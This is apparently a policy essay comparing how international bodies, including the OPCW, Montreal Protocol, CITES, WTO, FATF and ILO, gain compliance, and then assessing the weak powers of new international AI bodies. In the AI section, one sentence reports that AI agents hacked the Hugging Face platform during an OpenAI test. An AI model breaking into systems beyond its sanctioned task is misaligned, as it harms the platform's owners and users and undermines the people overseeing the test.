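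A shortage of money mostly limits how much an agency can help and check its members, but doesn't change its legal powers. It is harder to show that donors buy favourable judgements. In January 2020, for example, the WHO advised against the kind of travel restrictions that the United States, its largest donor, introduced the next day.

### Five states can block penalties

Syria's chemical weapons show that a veto can block action even when inspectors succeed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, and regularly inspects member states. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a *challenge inspection*. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the inspection can begin 12 hours after notification.

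On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia that Syria would join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its chemical weapons. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan and decided that, if Syria did not comply, it would impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

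By then, attacks with chlorine had begun. An OPCW fact-finding mission confirmed that chlorine had been used as a weapon, but it could not assign blame either. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created a joint UN-OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. The investigators blamed Syrian government forces for three chlorine attacks and the Islamic State group for an attack with mustard agent. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to impose sanctions over the government's attacks.

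On 4 April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. The investigators' mandate was due to expire that November. On 24 October Russia vetoed an extension, arguing that the Council should wait for their report. The report came two days later and blamed the Syrian government. Russia dismissed it, partly because the investigators had not visited the site of the attack. This was a real gap in their work, but Russia had blocked the extension before it saw the findings. Russia vetoed two more attempts to extend the mandate, on 16 and 17 November, and the investigation ended.

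The OPCW's members then did what they could without the Security Council. In June 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation itself identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. The team set up to do this blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. In April 2021 members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the OPCW. Wasil notes that stricter penalties stalled in the Security Council, where Russia supported Syria. The suspension was still in force when rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

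Syria had accepted a strict treaty and stayed in it, and the investigators had enough evidence to name the attackers, so the veto is the best explanation for the lack of sanctions. The threat of air strikes in 2013 led to the removal of far more chemical weapons than any of the later findings did.

### States supply the evidence

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members promise not to make biological weapons and may share information about their laboratories. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the laboratory. Defectors later exposed the programme, and Russia admitted to it in 1992.

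Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it feared inspectors would learn companies' secrets.

Self-reporting matters less when outsiders can measure the same thing. In 2025 the United States did not send the UN its greenhouse gas emissions data, in breach of the climate convention. Robbie Andrew, a climate researcher in Norway, told Carbon Brief that independent groups can still "get pretty close" to the official figures for carbon dioxide. Detailed energy statistics make this fairly easy, but emissions from farming and land use are much harder to estimate. The energy statistics also come from the US government, which could stop publishing them.

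### What a better charter could fix

Better drafting would probably help most with getting information about whether states comply. The chemical and biological weapons treaties both ban a whole class of weapon, but only the chemical treaty's text provides for inspectors. States may refuse to accept such provisions, as the United States did in 2001 when it rejected a draft verification protocol for the biological weapons treaty.

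Rewriting the rules can solve some of the money problems. The General Assembly corrected its refund rule by a vote, and the WHO's members raised their own dues. But the United States already had a legal duty to pay the UN, so stating that duty more clearly would not make it pay.

The veto is harder to remove, because all five permanent members would have to ratify the change to the UN Charter. Designers can sometimes work around it. The OPCW's members created their new investigation by majority vote, and the snapback in the 2015 Iran deal let sanctions return without a Security Council vote to restore them. But an organisation that avoids the Security Council has only the penalties its own members gave it, and the OPCW's were too weak to stop Syria.

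States' ability to leave seems the hardest problem to fix through treaty drafting. The WHO's founders omitted a withdrawal clause, but two governments have left anyway. North Korea used the withdrawal clause in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it is hard to believe that it would have stopped building a bomb if the clause had not existed. Most organisations require six months to a year's notice, which at least gives the other members time to bargain.

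Because states are sovereign, they must consent to be bound and can later leave. The need for consent is probably the most important of the five causes. States could have agreed to more secure funding and stronger inspections, but they mostly chose not to. The founders of the UN accepted the veto because the great powers would not have joined without it. Sometimes another cause is decisive, though. Syria had consented to the ban on chemical weapons, and Russia's veto protected it afterwards.

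### Were the agencies meant to bind anyone?

Another view is that the ability to bind states is the wrong test. Governments created many UN agencies to coordinate and advise, and such an agency can succeed without forcing states to do anything.

The International Telecommunication Union, for example, keeps a register of the radio frequencies and satellite orbits that countries use. Two neighbours that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other's signals, so once they have divided the frequencies, neither gains by switching to the other's. In the earlier formula, the gain from cheating (*g*) is zero or less, so a state complies even if nobody is watching and its reputation is not at stake.

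Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for runways, radio calls, pilots' licences and the like. A member can opt out of a standard by telling the organisation how its own practice differs. Most members have good reason to stay close to the common standards, because their airlines want to fly abroad. They benefit from coordination, and other countries can also refuse to recognise a licence that falls below the minimum.

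The American withdrawals test this argument, because they show what a government hostile to much of the UN system still wants from it. The list of 66 bodies the United States is leaving does not include the aviation, telecommunications or postal agencies. The Congressional Research Service counts the country as a member of 11 of the 15 specialised agencies, a figure that already excludes UNESCO. American government scientists also helped the WHO choose the strains for the seasonal flu vaccine in 2025, after the country had announced its withdrawal from the organisation, and a senior official said that such limited involvement might continue.

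Coordination does not remove every conflict. All countries gain from a working postal system, but the United States was prepared to leave it over postal rates. The argument also covers only some of what agencies do. When a state reports an outbreak or admits nuclear inspectors, it accepts a burden partly for the benefit of others. Governments made those duties binding, so it is fair to ask whether governments fulfil them.

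The same organisation can succeed at one kind of task and fail at another. Compliance with the International Maritime Organization's rules on tanker design was almost perfect, partly because ports could detain ships. In 2025 its members tried to agree on a measure to cut the shipping industry's greenhouse gas emissions, but they put off the decision after the United States threatened countries that supported it with tariffs and their negotiators with the loss of visa rights. The United States has announced no plan to leave the organisation.

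## How well has material leverage worked for the bodies that have it?

Most international bodies that use material leverage get it from governments, companies and banks, which refuse to deal with a rule-breaker when the body advises or permits them to. The results vary widely because these outsiders have their own reasons for helping or not.

### Tankers that nobody would insure

In *Regime Design Matters* (1994), the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared the limits on oil discharges from tankers, which captains widely ignored, with the later requirement for separate ballast tanks. The comparison is a good one because both rules dealt with the same industry, governments and type of pollution. By the end of 1991, 98 per cent of the large tankers built after 1982 had the required equipment, even though separate tanks made a ship more expensive and earned its owner nothing.

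A captain could break the discharge limit alone, but an owner who wanted to avoid the equipment rule needed several other companies to cooperate. A shipyard had to build the tanker, a *classification society* (a private firm that certifies that ships meet technical standards) had to approve it, and an insurer had to cover it. Each of these companies had more to lose from an illegal ship than it could gain from one customer. Even if they all agreed, a port could still detain the ship.

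This kind of leverage weakens when shipowners can find other companies to insure and certify their ships. Since 2022, hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil to avoid Western sanctions, often under the flags of countries that check very little and with insurance that port officials cannot verify. These ships avoid the same insurers and classification societies that made the ballast tank rules work, though the sanctions are unrelated to those rules.

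### The ozone treaty's trade ban and fund

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had to deal with *free-riding*, which means benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. The ozone layer protects every country, including any that keep using the chemicals that damage it. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a note for the negotiators of a plastics treaty, describes two problems this creates: how to give countries outside a treaty a reason to join, and how to stop them from profiting if they don't.

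The treaty's answer, in UNEP's *Article 4*, was to restrict trade with non-members in stages.

1. Within a year of the treaty taking effect in 1989, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members.
2. From 1993, developing-country members could no longer export the chemicals to non-members. An amendment agreed in 1990 extended this to all members.
3. Members drew up a list of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Those that did not object to the list had to stop importing these products from non-members.

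A non-member can escape the restrictions by submitting data showing that it keeps to the same limits. Under the same article, a state counts as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. States therefore face renewed pressure to join whenever members agree to control another chemical.

Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about what the restrictions were for. Some thought the main aim was to get as many countries as possible to join. Others mostly wanted to stop factories from moving to non-member countries, and saw wide membership as a side effect.

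The ban seriously threatened countries that imported the chemicals or exported refrigerators. It worried China and India less, because they had large home markets and could make the chemicals themselves. Both stayed out at first, arguing that the rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for the change. In 1990 members created the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They gave it $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

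Every UN member state now belongs to the treaty, and members have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals. It is hard to say how much of this the trade ban achieved, because the fund came soon after it and chemical companies were already developing profitable substitutes. The order of events suggests that money mattered to China and India, since the ban alone had not been enough. Taiwan is better evidence that the ban worked. It could not join, because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it adopted the treaty's limits anyway to protect its exports.

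DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, calls the treaty's history "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular". The ozone problem was unusual because a small number of companies made the chemicals responsible, and their customers could switch to something else without changing how they lived.

Members have also dealt with breaches mostly through a mix of pressure and help. When Russia announced in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, the others restricted its exports of the chemicals, and international donors then paid to close the factories that made them. Cheating is unusually easy to detect because the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government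 closed illegal factories, and emissions fell soon afterwards.

### Suspending trade in wildlife

The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), which banned the ivory trade in 1989, requires permits for trade in about 40,000 species. If a member breaks the rules, a committee of elected member governments can recommend that the others stop trading with it in some or all of these species. Most governments follow the recommendation and refuse the country's permits at the border. CITES is less strict with non-members than the Montreal Protocol, because its members may trade with a non-member that issues comparable documents.

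In July 2014 the committee gave Thailand until the following March to control its domestic ivory market or lose all its trade in species covered by CITES. That trade included orchids, a valuable export. Thailand passed an ivory law in January 2015. The monitoring group TRAFFIC counted more than 14,000 ivory items on sale in Bangkok in 2014 and 283 in 2016.

Mexico also reacted quickly, but achieved less. Illegal nets set for the totoaba, a protected fish, were drowning the vaquita, a porpoise with perhaps ten left. In March 2023 CITES suspended Mexico's commercial trade in listed species, which threatened its exports of reptile leather and live animals. Mexico submitted a better protection plan, and the suspension ended after less than three weeks. But writing the plan was much easier than policing the fishing grounds. The suspension also could not affect the smugglers who sell totoaba to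 China, because they had never used permits.

CITES can also suspend trade with a country that fails to submit annual reports three years in a row. Many of the affected countries are poor and have few officials to do the paperwork. The managerial school would treat this as incapacity and offer training. Suspending trade hurts people who legally hunt, farm or collect wild species, even though they have no control over whether a ministry files its reports.

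### Retaliation through the WTO

A dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) can end in trade penalties, but it takes several years to get there.

1. The complaining government must first try to settle the dispute through talks, usually for 60 days.
2. If the talks fail, a panel of experts decides whether the other government has broken a trade agreement. Either side can appeal.
3. Members adopt the ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. No single government can veto it.
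4. The loser gets a reasonable period, normally no more than 15 months, to change its policy.
5. If it does not, the winner can ask to raise tariffs on the loser's goods. Arbitrators limit the amount to the trade that the winner is losing.

This procedure worked well for Canada and Mexico, which complained about an American law requiring shops to label meat with its country of origin. In December 2015 arbitrators let them impose penalties worth about $1 billion a year between them. Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork less than two weeks later. American exporters had a strong reason to lobby for repeal, because Canada and Mexico were among their largest customers.

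A right to retaliate is of little use to a country with a small market, as Antigua and Barbuda found. It won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators authorised retaliation worth $21 million a year. Tariffs would have raised prices for fewer than 100,000 islanders with little effect on the United States, so the arbitrators let Antigua suspend protection of American copyrights and patents. It has never done so, and the United States has not changed its law to comply with the ruling.

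The penalties also apply only to the future. A government can keep an illegal tariff in place for several years while the case continues and owe nothing for that period.

Since December 2019 governments have had an even easier way to avoid penalties. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges to hear a case. Every WTO member must agree to each appointment, and the United States has blocked replacements for judges whose terms expired. American governments of both parties have accused the judges of inventing obligations that members never accepted. A government that loses before a panel can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, and the other members cannot adopt the ruling until the appeal is over. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case that the European Union brought against its ban on exporting nickel ore.

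More than 50 WTO members, including the EU and China, have agreed to use a substitute appeals process among themselves. The EU has also given itself the power to retaliate when an opponent appeals to the empty court. These arrangements allow some disputes to proceed, but the United States takes no part in the substitute process. Any member can still block the appointment of appeal judges, because the WTO's founders removed only the veto over individual rulings.

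### The grey list and the banks

The G7, a group of rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering (hiding the criminal origin of money). The FATF now also covers the financing of terrorism and of weapons of mass destruction. It has no treaty and cannot fine anyone, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its recommendations, largely because refusing might hurt their banks.

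#### How a country gets on the list

FATF's evaluators check a country's laws and how well those laws work in practice. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper by Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), describes a visit of about ten working days, followed by at least 27 weeks of drafting and argument before FATF's members discuss the report.

If the country has serious weaknesses and makes too little progress on them, experts draw up an action plan. According to Uganda's financial intelligence agency, the government then makes a high-level political commitment to the plan, and the country goes on the *grey list*, officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The country reports regularly on its progress. Once it has completed the plan, experts visit to check that the reforms will last, and FATF's members decide by consensus whether to take it off the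 list (FIA, 2025).

Countries that have serious weaknesses and do not cooperate go on the *black list*. FATF asks its members to apply extra checks to these countries and, in the worst cases, countermeasures such as limits on financial dealings.

The grey list itself imposes no restrictions, but national regulators tell their banks to take it into account. The US Treasury did this after FATF updated its lists in October 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). Many banks use automated systems that require more paperwork for payments involving a listed country. Some banks decide that customers there are not worth the trouble and close their accounts, a practice known as *de-risking*.

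#### How much money stays away

The best-known estimate of how grey-listing affects capital flows comes from an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). It studied 81 mostly emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017, 28 of which FATF had grey-listed. Kida and Paetzold used a machine-learning method to choose control variables from 2,842 candidates, including American interest rates and each country's credit rating. Around the time of listing, foreign capital inflows were lower by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP, with a margin of error from about 4.6 to 10.5 per cent.

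Lagarda and Verastegui studied 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, and found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, much less than Kida and Paetzold found. The two estimates are comparable because both measure flows against quarterly GDP. In a country that produces $25 billion a quarter, Kida and Paetzold's estimate implies that about $1.9 billion less comes in each quarter, and Lagarda and Verastegui's implies $325 million to $650 million less.

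The lower estimate seems more reliable, because it draws on more listings and because a separate test found a sudden drop of similar size when FATF published its decisions. In the IMF paper, quarters close to a listing made up only 0.7 per cent of the data, and the estimate fell to 4.8 per cent over a shorter period. But Lagarda and Verastegui tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing, so their estimate may leave out investors who left during the evaluation. They also found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflow returned after a country left the list.

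The fall may not be so general. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse, 2019) found that international banks moved money away from listed countries, but its main analysis included only the ten listed countries with complete enough data. When all 47 countries that FATF listed in the period are included, the estimated effect shrinks to about 2 per cent of bank lending and could be due to chance. Banks can also judge risk using dozens of other official lists and private companies that investigate individual customers, so they may learn little from an announcement about a whole country.

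Governments nevertheless act as if being listed harms them. Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against financing terrorism. During its four years on the grey list from 2018, Pakistan completed a long action plan and convicted Hafiz Saeed of terrorist financing. India and the United States blame him for the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. As with the American trafficking rankings, a threat can change policy if ministers believe it, even when the actual penalty is small. This may not last if more ministers find that being listed does little harm.

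*"Black and grey" lists*, from Madagascar's financial intelligence agency, SAMIFIN, gives FATF's own tally to October 2024. FATF had reviewed 137 countries and territories and publicly named 112, of which 85 had made the reforms and left the process. This is an impressive record of compliance, but countries leave the list by completing an action plan, and nobody has shown that doing so reduces the amount of dirty money. Lagarda and Verastegui say clearly that their results do not address this.

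#### Who gets listed

Poor countries have suffered most from FATF's list because they depend on a few foreign banks for trade and remittances. The losses that Lagarda and Verastegui measured were concentrated in emerging and developing economies. In October 2024, FATF changed its criteria to focus on rich countries, its own members, and countries with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion (FATF 2024). It will now list the least developed countries only if they pose a significant risk, and may first give them two years to improve. FATF expected this to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists in the next round of evaluations.

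Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, argued in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) that FATF should also hold the big financial centres to higher standards, because they still help illicit money move around the world. FATF does sometimes list rich places, such as Monaco, which was on the grey list until 30 October 2026. FATF removed Bulgaria, Ivory Coast and the Democratic Republic of the Congo at the same time, but it kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about its slow reforms (Ghosh and Strohecker, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, 2026).

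FATF has a harder time explaining why Russia is on neither list, even though Ukraine has repeatedly asked for it to be blacklisted. FATF has suspended Russia's membership, and FATF (2026) confirmed in June that the suspension still stood. But members decide by consensus, so a country with a few influential allies can avoid a listing that a country without them would get.

The black list has hardly changed how Iran and North Korea behave, the only two countries facing countermeasures. Both were already under heavy sanctions, so they had few links with foreign banks to lose. Myanmar, the third country on the list, faces only extra checks.

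### The labour organisation's last resort

Myanmar's military government has also faced the strongest measure available to the International Labour Organization (ILO). Under Article 33 of the ILO's constitution, if a state ignores the recommendations of a formal inquiry, the Governing Body can ask the annual conference to take whatever action it considers "wise and expedient". The article lists no penalties. The ILO has little to withhold, so in practice it asks others to act.

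It has done this only three times in more than a century, first in 2000, after an inquiry found that Myanmar's army forced villagers to carry supplies and build roads. The resolution asked governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar and make sure they did not support forced labour. Sixteen governments voted against it, according to *Why democracy in Myanmar demands an Article 33 Resolution* (2025) by ITUC-Asia Pacific, a trade union group.

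Few governments announced new measures in response, although some companies left. Myanmar accepted an ILO liaison officer in 2002 and a procedure for victims' complaints in 2007, and banned forced labour in 2012. By then the generals had begun a wider political opening, so the resolution was only partly responsible for these changes. The ILO's judgement also helped determine when Myanmar regained its European Union trade preferences, which the EU had withdrawn in 1997 because of forced labour and restored in 2013 after the ILO reported progress.

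In Belarus the order was reversed, and the results were worse. An ILO inquiry reported in 2004 that the government was suppressing independent trade unions. The EU withdrew Belarus's trade preferences in 2007, but they covered only a small part of its exports, and President Lukashenko did not give way. The ILO did not invoke Article 33 until 2023. Scoop's *This Year's International Labour Conference* reports overwhelming support from governments and employers for the unions' proposal to invoke it, which also demanded access to imprisoned union leaders. By then Western governments had already imposed much broader sanctions over repression and the war in Ukraine, and Belarus relied on Russia for trade and loans.

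The third case was Myanmar again, in June 2025, four years after a military coup. According to the human rights group Fortify Rights (2025), the resolution asked members to review investments and supply chains, and the supply of weapons, jet fuel and money to the military. It passed by consensus, but the US-ASEAN Business Council's *The ILO Invocation of Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025) records objections from China, Russia, Belarus and Laos. China and Russia had the most to withhold because they are Myanmar's main arms suppliers. The military dismissed the resolution as "politically motivated" (The Star, *Myanmar junta says UN labour resolution politically motivated*, 2025).

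### A club with a tariff around it

The economist William Nordhaus has proposed using trade to solve the free-riding problem in climate policy. "Think of the treaty as a club," he told an audience in Austria, according to IIASA's *William Nordhaus: a new model for climate treaties* (2014). Members would all charge at least an agreed price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. They would also put a small tariff on all imports from non-members, however much carbon went into making them.

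As a simplified example, suppose that joining would cost a country $3 billion a year more than it would gain from a cooler climate, and that it exports $100 billion of goods. If the country bears the whole cost of the tariff, staying out costs it the following amounts.

| Share of its exports going to club members | 2% tariff | 4% tariff | 10% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
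| 50% | $1 billion | $2 billion | $5 billion |
| 80% | $1.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $8 billion |

The country joins only if staying out costs it more than the $3 billion cost of joining, so a 4 per cent tariff is enough if the club buys 80 per cent of its exports, but not if the club buys half. A club therefore struggles to attract new members until it is large. Countries make their cheapest emissions cuts first, so doubling the carbon price can roughly quadruple the cost of joining. At $12 billion, none of the tariffs in the table would be high enough.

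*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) runs a much fuller version of this calculation for 15 regions of the world. Without penalties, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. With small tariffs, a large coalition held together and made deep cuts. Dennis Peterson's *Climate Club*, a policy proposal based on the model, reports high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 a tonne with a 4 per cent tariff. Lower carbon prices needed smaller tariffs. At $100 a tonne, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring every region in, and deeper cuts would have to wait for cheaper technology.

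This supports the enforcement school's prediction that stricter rules need larger penalties. But the model assumes that countries outside the club do not retaliate, and a general tariff on non-members would probably break WTO rules. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. Changing the law would be difficult now, and governments can also use tariffs against climate policy, as American threats over shipping emissions showed.

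The club also needs a large market to start it. The G7 launched a body called the Climate Club in 2022, but it has no common carbon price or tariff. Countries have joined readily, as Nordhaus's model would predict for a club that requires so little of its members.

### What makes leverage work

Leverage depends first on someone controlling something that the state cannot easily get elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol's early members included most of the large producers of ozone-damaging chemicals, and Canada and Mexico bought goods that American farmers could not quickly sell to anyone else. A threat to withhold supplies or purchases does little when the state has alternatives. China and India could make the ozone-damaging chemicals themselves, and Iran could make its own nuclear fuel.

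The people who control the good must also be willing to withhold it. Insurers refused unsafe tankers to protect their own business, and banks avoid countries listed by FATF to stay out of trouble with regulators. Under Article 33 of its constitution, the ILO had to ask governments to give up trade or arms sales for the sake of workers in another country, and most preferred not to. Self-interest probably matters more than how strongly a body's rules are worded, since FATF influences banks without a treaty, while the ILO struggled to persuade governments despite having one of the oldest international constitutions still in force.

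Material leverage works better when the body can see the conduct that matters. Inspectors could see ballast tanks, and scientists could measure CFC-11. But FATF can see laws and prosecutions much more easily than laundered money, and CITES can read Mexico's plan to protect the vaquita more easily than it can count illegal nets. A state can therefore satisfy either body without stopping the laundering or the illegal fishing.

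Joining must also bring benefits that make the rules worth keeping. The Multilateral Fund provided such benefits to poorer countries, which made the trade ban easier to defend as fair. Threats without such benefits can still produce compliance, as the grey list does, but they give governments more reason to look for ways to escape the rules.

Using leverage encourages states to build alternatives over time. After Western governments cut Iranian and Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments, Russia expanded its own system and Chinese banks used theirs more. Neither has replaced SWIFT, but a threat to exclude a country from Western finance is weaker once that country has another way to pay for imports, and countries that expect to be excluded have the most reason to build one.

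Depending on one powerful market creates a different risk. Several of these bodies get much of their force from access to American banks and consumers, which few countries can do without. The United States can withdraw its support, as it did from the WTO's appeals system, and no other member has a market large enough to make it reverse that decision.

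## What can today's international AI bodies make anyone do?

The international bodies that governments have founded for AI can publish findings, hold meetings and compare test results, but they cannot penalise a state or a company. A tanker owner who broke the ballast rules could lose an insurer, and a grey-listed country can lose access to foreign banks. Nobody risks a comparable loss by ignoring the AI bodies.

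| Body | Origin | What it can do | Power over those who refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Assess existing research and report once a year | None |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Bring governments, companies and others together for up to two days a year | None |
| Network of AI safety and security institutes | Ten founding members, 2024 | Compare methods and run joint tests | None, beyond what each member's own law provides |
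| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | Treaty signed in Shanghai, 2026 | Coordinate standards, training and access to AI | None among its listed functions |

### Evidence without access

The UN General Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote on 26 August 2025. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets the Panel at 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose interests that could affect their independence. They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, and shorter briefs on particular subjects when they see a need.

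People soon called the Panel an "IPCC for AI". But the resolution does not require governments to approve the Panel's text, as they do the IPCC's summaries. As a result, delegates have no formal chance to remove a chart they dislike, but no government has endorsed the findings either.

The Panel also has less access to evidence than climate scientists do. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide in the air, but much of the evidence about frontier AI is inside a few companies. The resolution gives the Panel no right to examine an unreleased model, read a company's safety tests or demand an account of an accident, so it may never learn about a near miss that a company keeps secret.

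The resolution limits both the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain", so neither covers military AI. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) points out that this leaves unclear how they should treat dual-use technology. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its network or help an army attack one. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, under a treaty on conventional weapons.

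The Panel released its first report, which it called preliminary, in July 2026. According to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026), the report covered both risks and opportunities, and presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. That summer, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI test. In September the Panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". The Panel can therefore respond to events within months, without waiting for its annual report.

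The Panel's future is not secure. The General Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and on what terms, during its 82nd session, which runs from September 2027 to September 2028. The resolution also provides no new money for their staff. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and invited donations, including from companies. The UN must disclose these donations. Chatham House reports that some experts worry that relying on technology firms for money could compromise the Panel's independence.

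### Meetings in Geneva, New York and Bridgetown

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said that 111 of those countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The Dialogue cannot take decisions, and it ends with a summary by its two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, are also to seek "common understandings" among governments on priorities, which will feed into the review.

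On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue) briefed the UN Security Council and called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for much stricter controls. The Council is the only UN organ that could order governments to restrain AI companies, but a briefing doesn't commit it to anything, and the United States and China can each veto an order. The day before the briefing, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The three companies could disclose their own incidents without any action by the Council.

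Two months later, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. At its close on 23 November, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that could not manage this alone (UN News, carried by allAfrica, 2026). He wanted states to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

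The summit did not settle who would carry out the oversight, or what would happen to a company that refused to cooperate. Its Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity urges governments, businesses and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of computing power for these countries. Such help would matter to a government that cannot test a model in its own languages, but it would not restrain the companies that build the models. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline.

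Two leaders at Bridgetown proposed using market access as leverage. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the right to cut off a company's models in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". In a video message, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security in order to sell in a market. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Call. A government could impose either condition on its own market without waiting for the UN, although a company would lose less by giving up Barbados than France.

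### Tests by permission

Government institutes that test AI models have the most technical skill of any of these bodies. Britain set up the first in 2023. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union, but not China, launched a network of such institutes in San Francisco. Britain and the United States have since dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

The network has no treaty and cannot require anyone to submit a model. In an early exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and found that small differences in method could change the results. This work is useful because governments cannot agree that a model is dangerous if their tests give different results. The institutes could get Llama 3.1 because anyone could download it, but to test a company's unreleased model, an institute usually needs the company's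 agreement. Britain gave its institute no legal power to require access.

IAEA inspectors also need consent, but a state gives it in a binding agreement and, unlike an AI company that only volunteered its model, cannot lawfully withdraw it whenever an inspection becomes awkward. A company's refusal would still attract attention, particularly if its competitors had cooperated, so the institutes have some moral authority over companies that want to look responsible. The European Union can go further because its AI Act binds companies that sell there, but that power comes from European law, not from the network.

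### China's organisation in Shanghai

WAICO is the only one of these bodies with a founding treaty, which 29 states signed on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Guterres attended the ceremony and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping proposed in 2023. Five more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

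By November the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization had 38 founding members. On 9 November China's foreign ministry said that China had been the first to ratify the organization's treaty (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, for the state news agency Xinhua). The treaty takes effect after three ratifications, so at that point it needed two more.

According to the international lawyer Magliveras (2026), who analysed the agreement, WAICO deals only with civilian AI, like the UN bodies. Its functions include matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, training, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source software. It will have a Secretariat and a Council of all members, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of the membership must attend. If all 38 founders join, 26 would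 make a quorum and 18 votes could then carry a decision, so China would have no formal veto.

Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles without a further treaty. Even then, it would have no inspectors to check whether members followed them, and a member could leave on one year's notice. He also worries that WAICO could start work with only three members. Two would then make a quorum, and the organisation would be little more than an arrangement between two governments.

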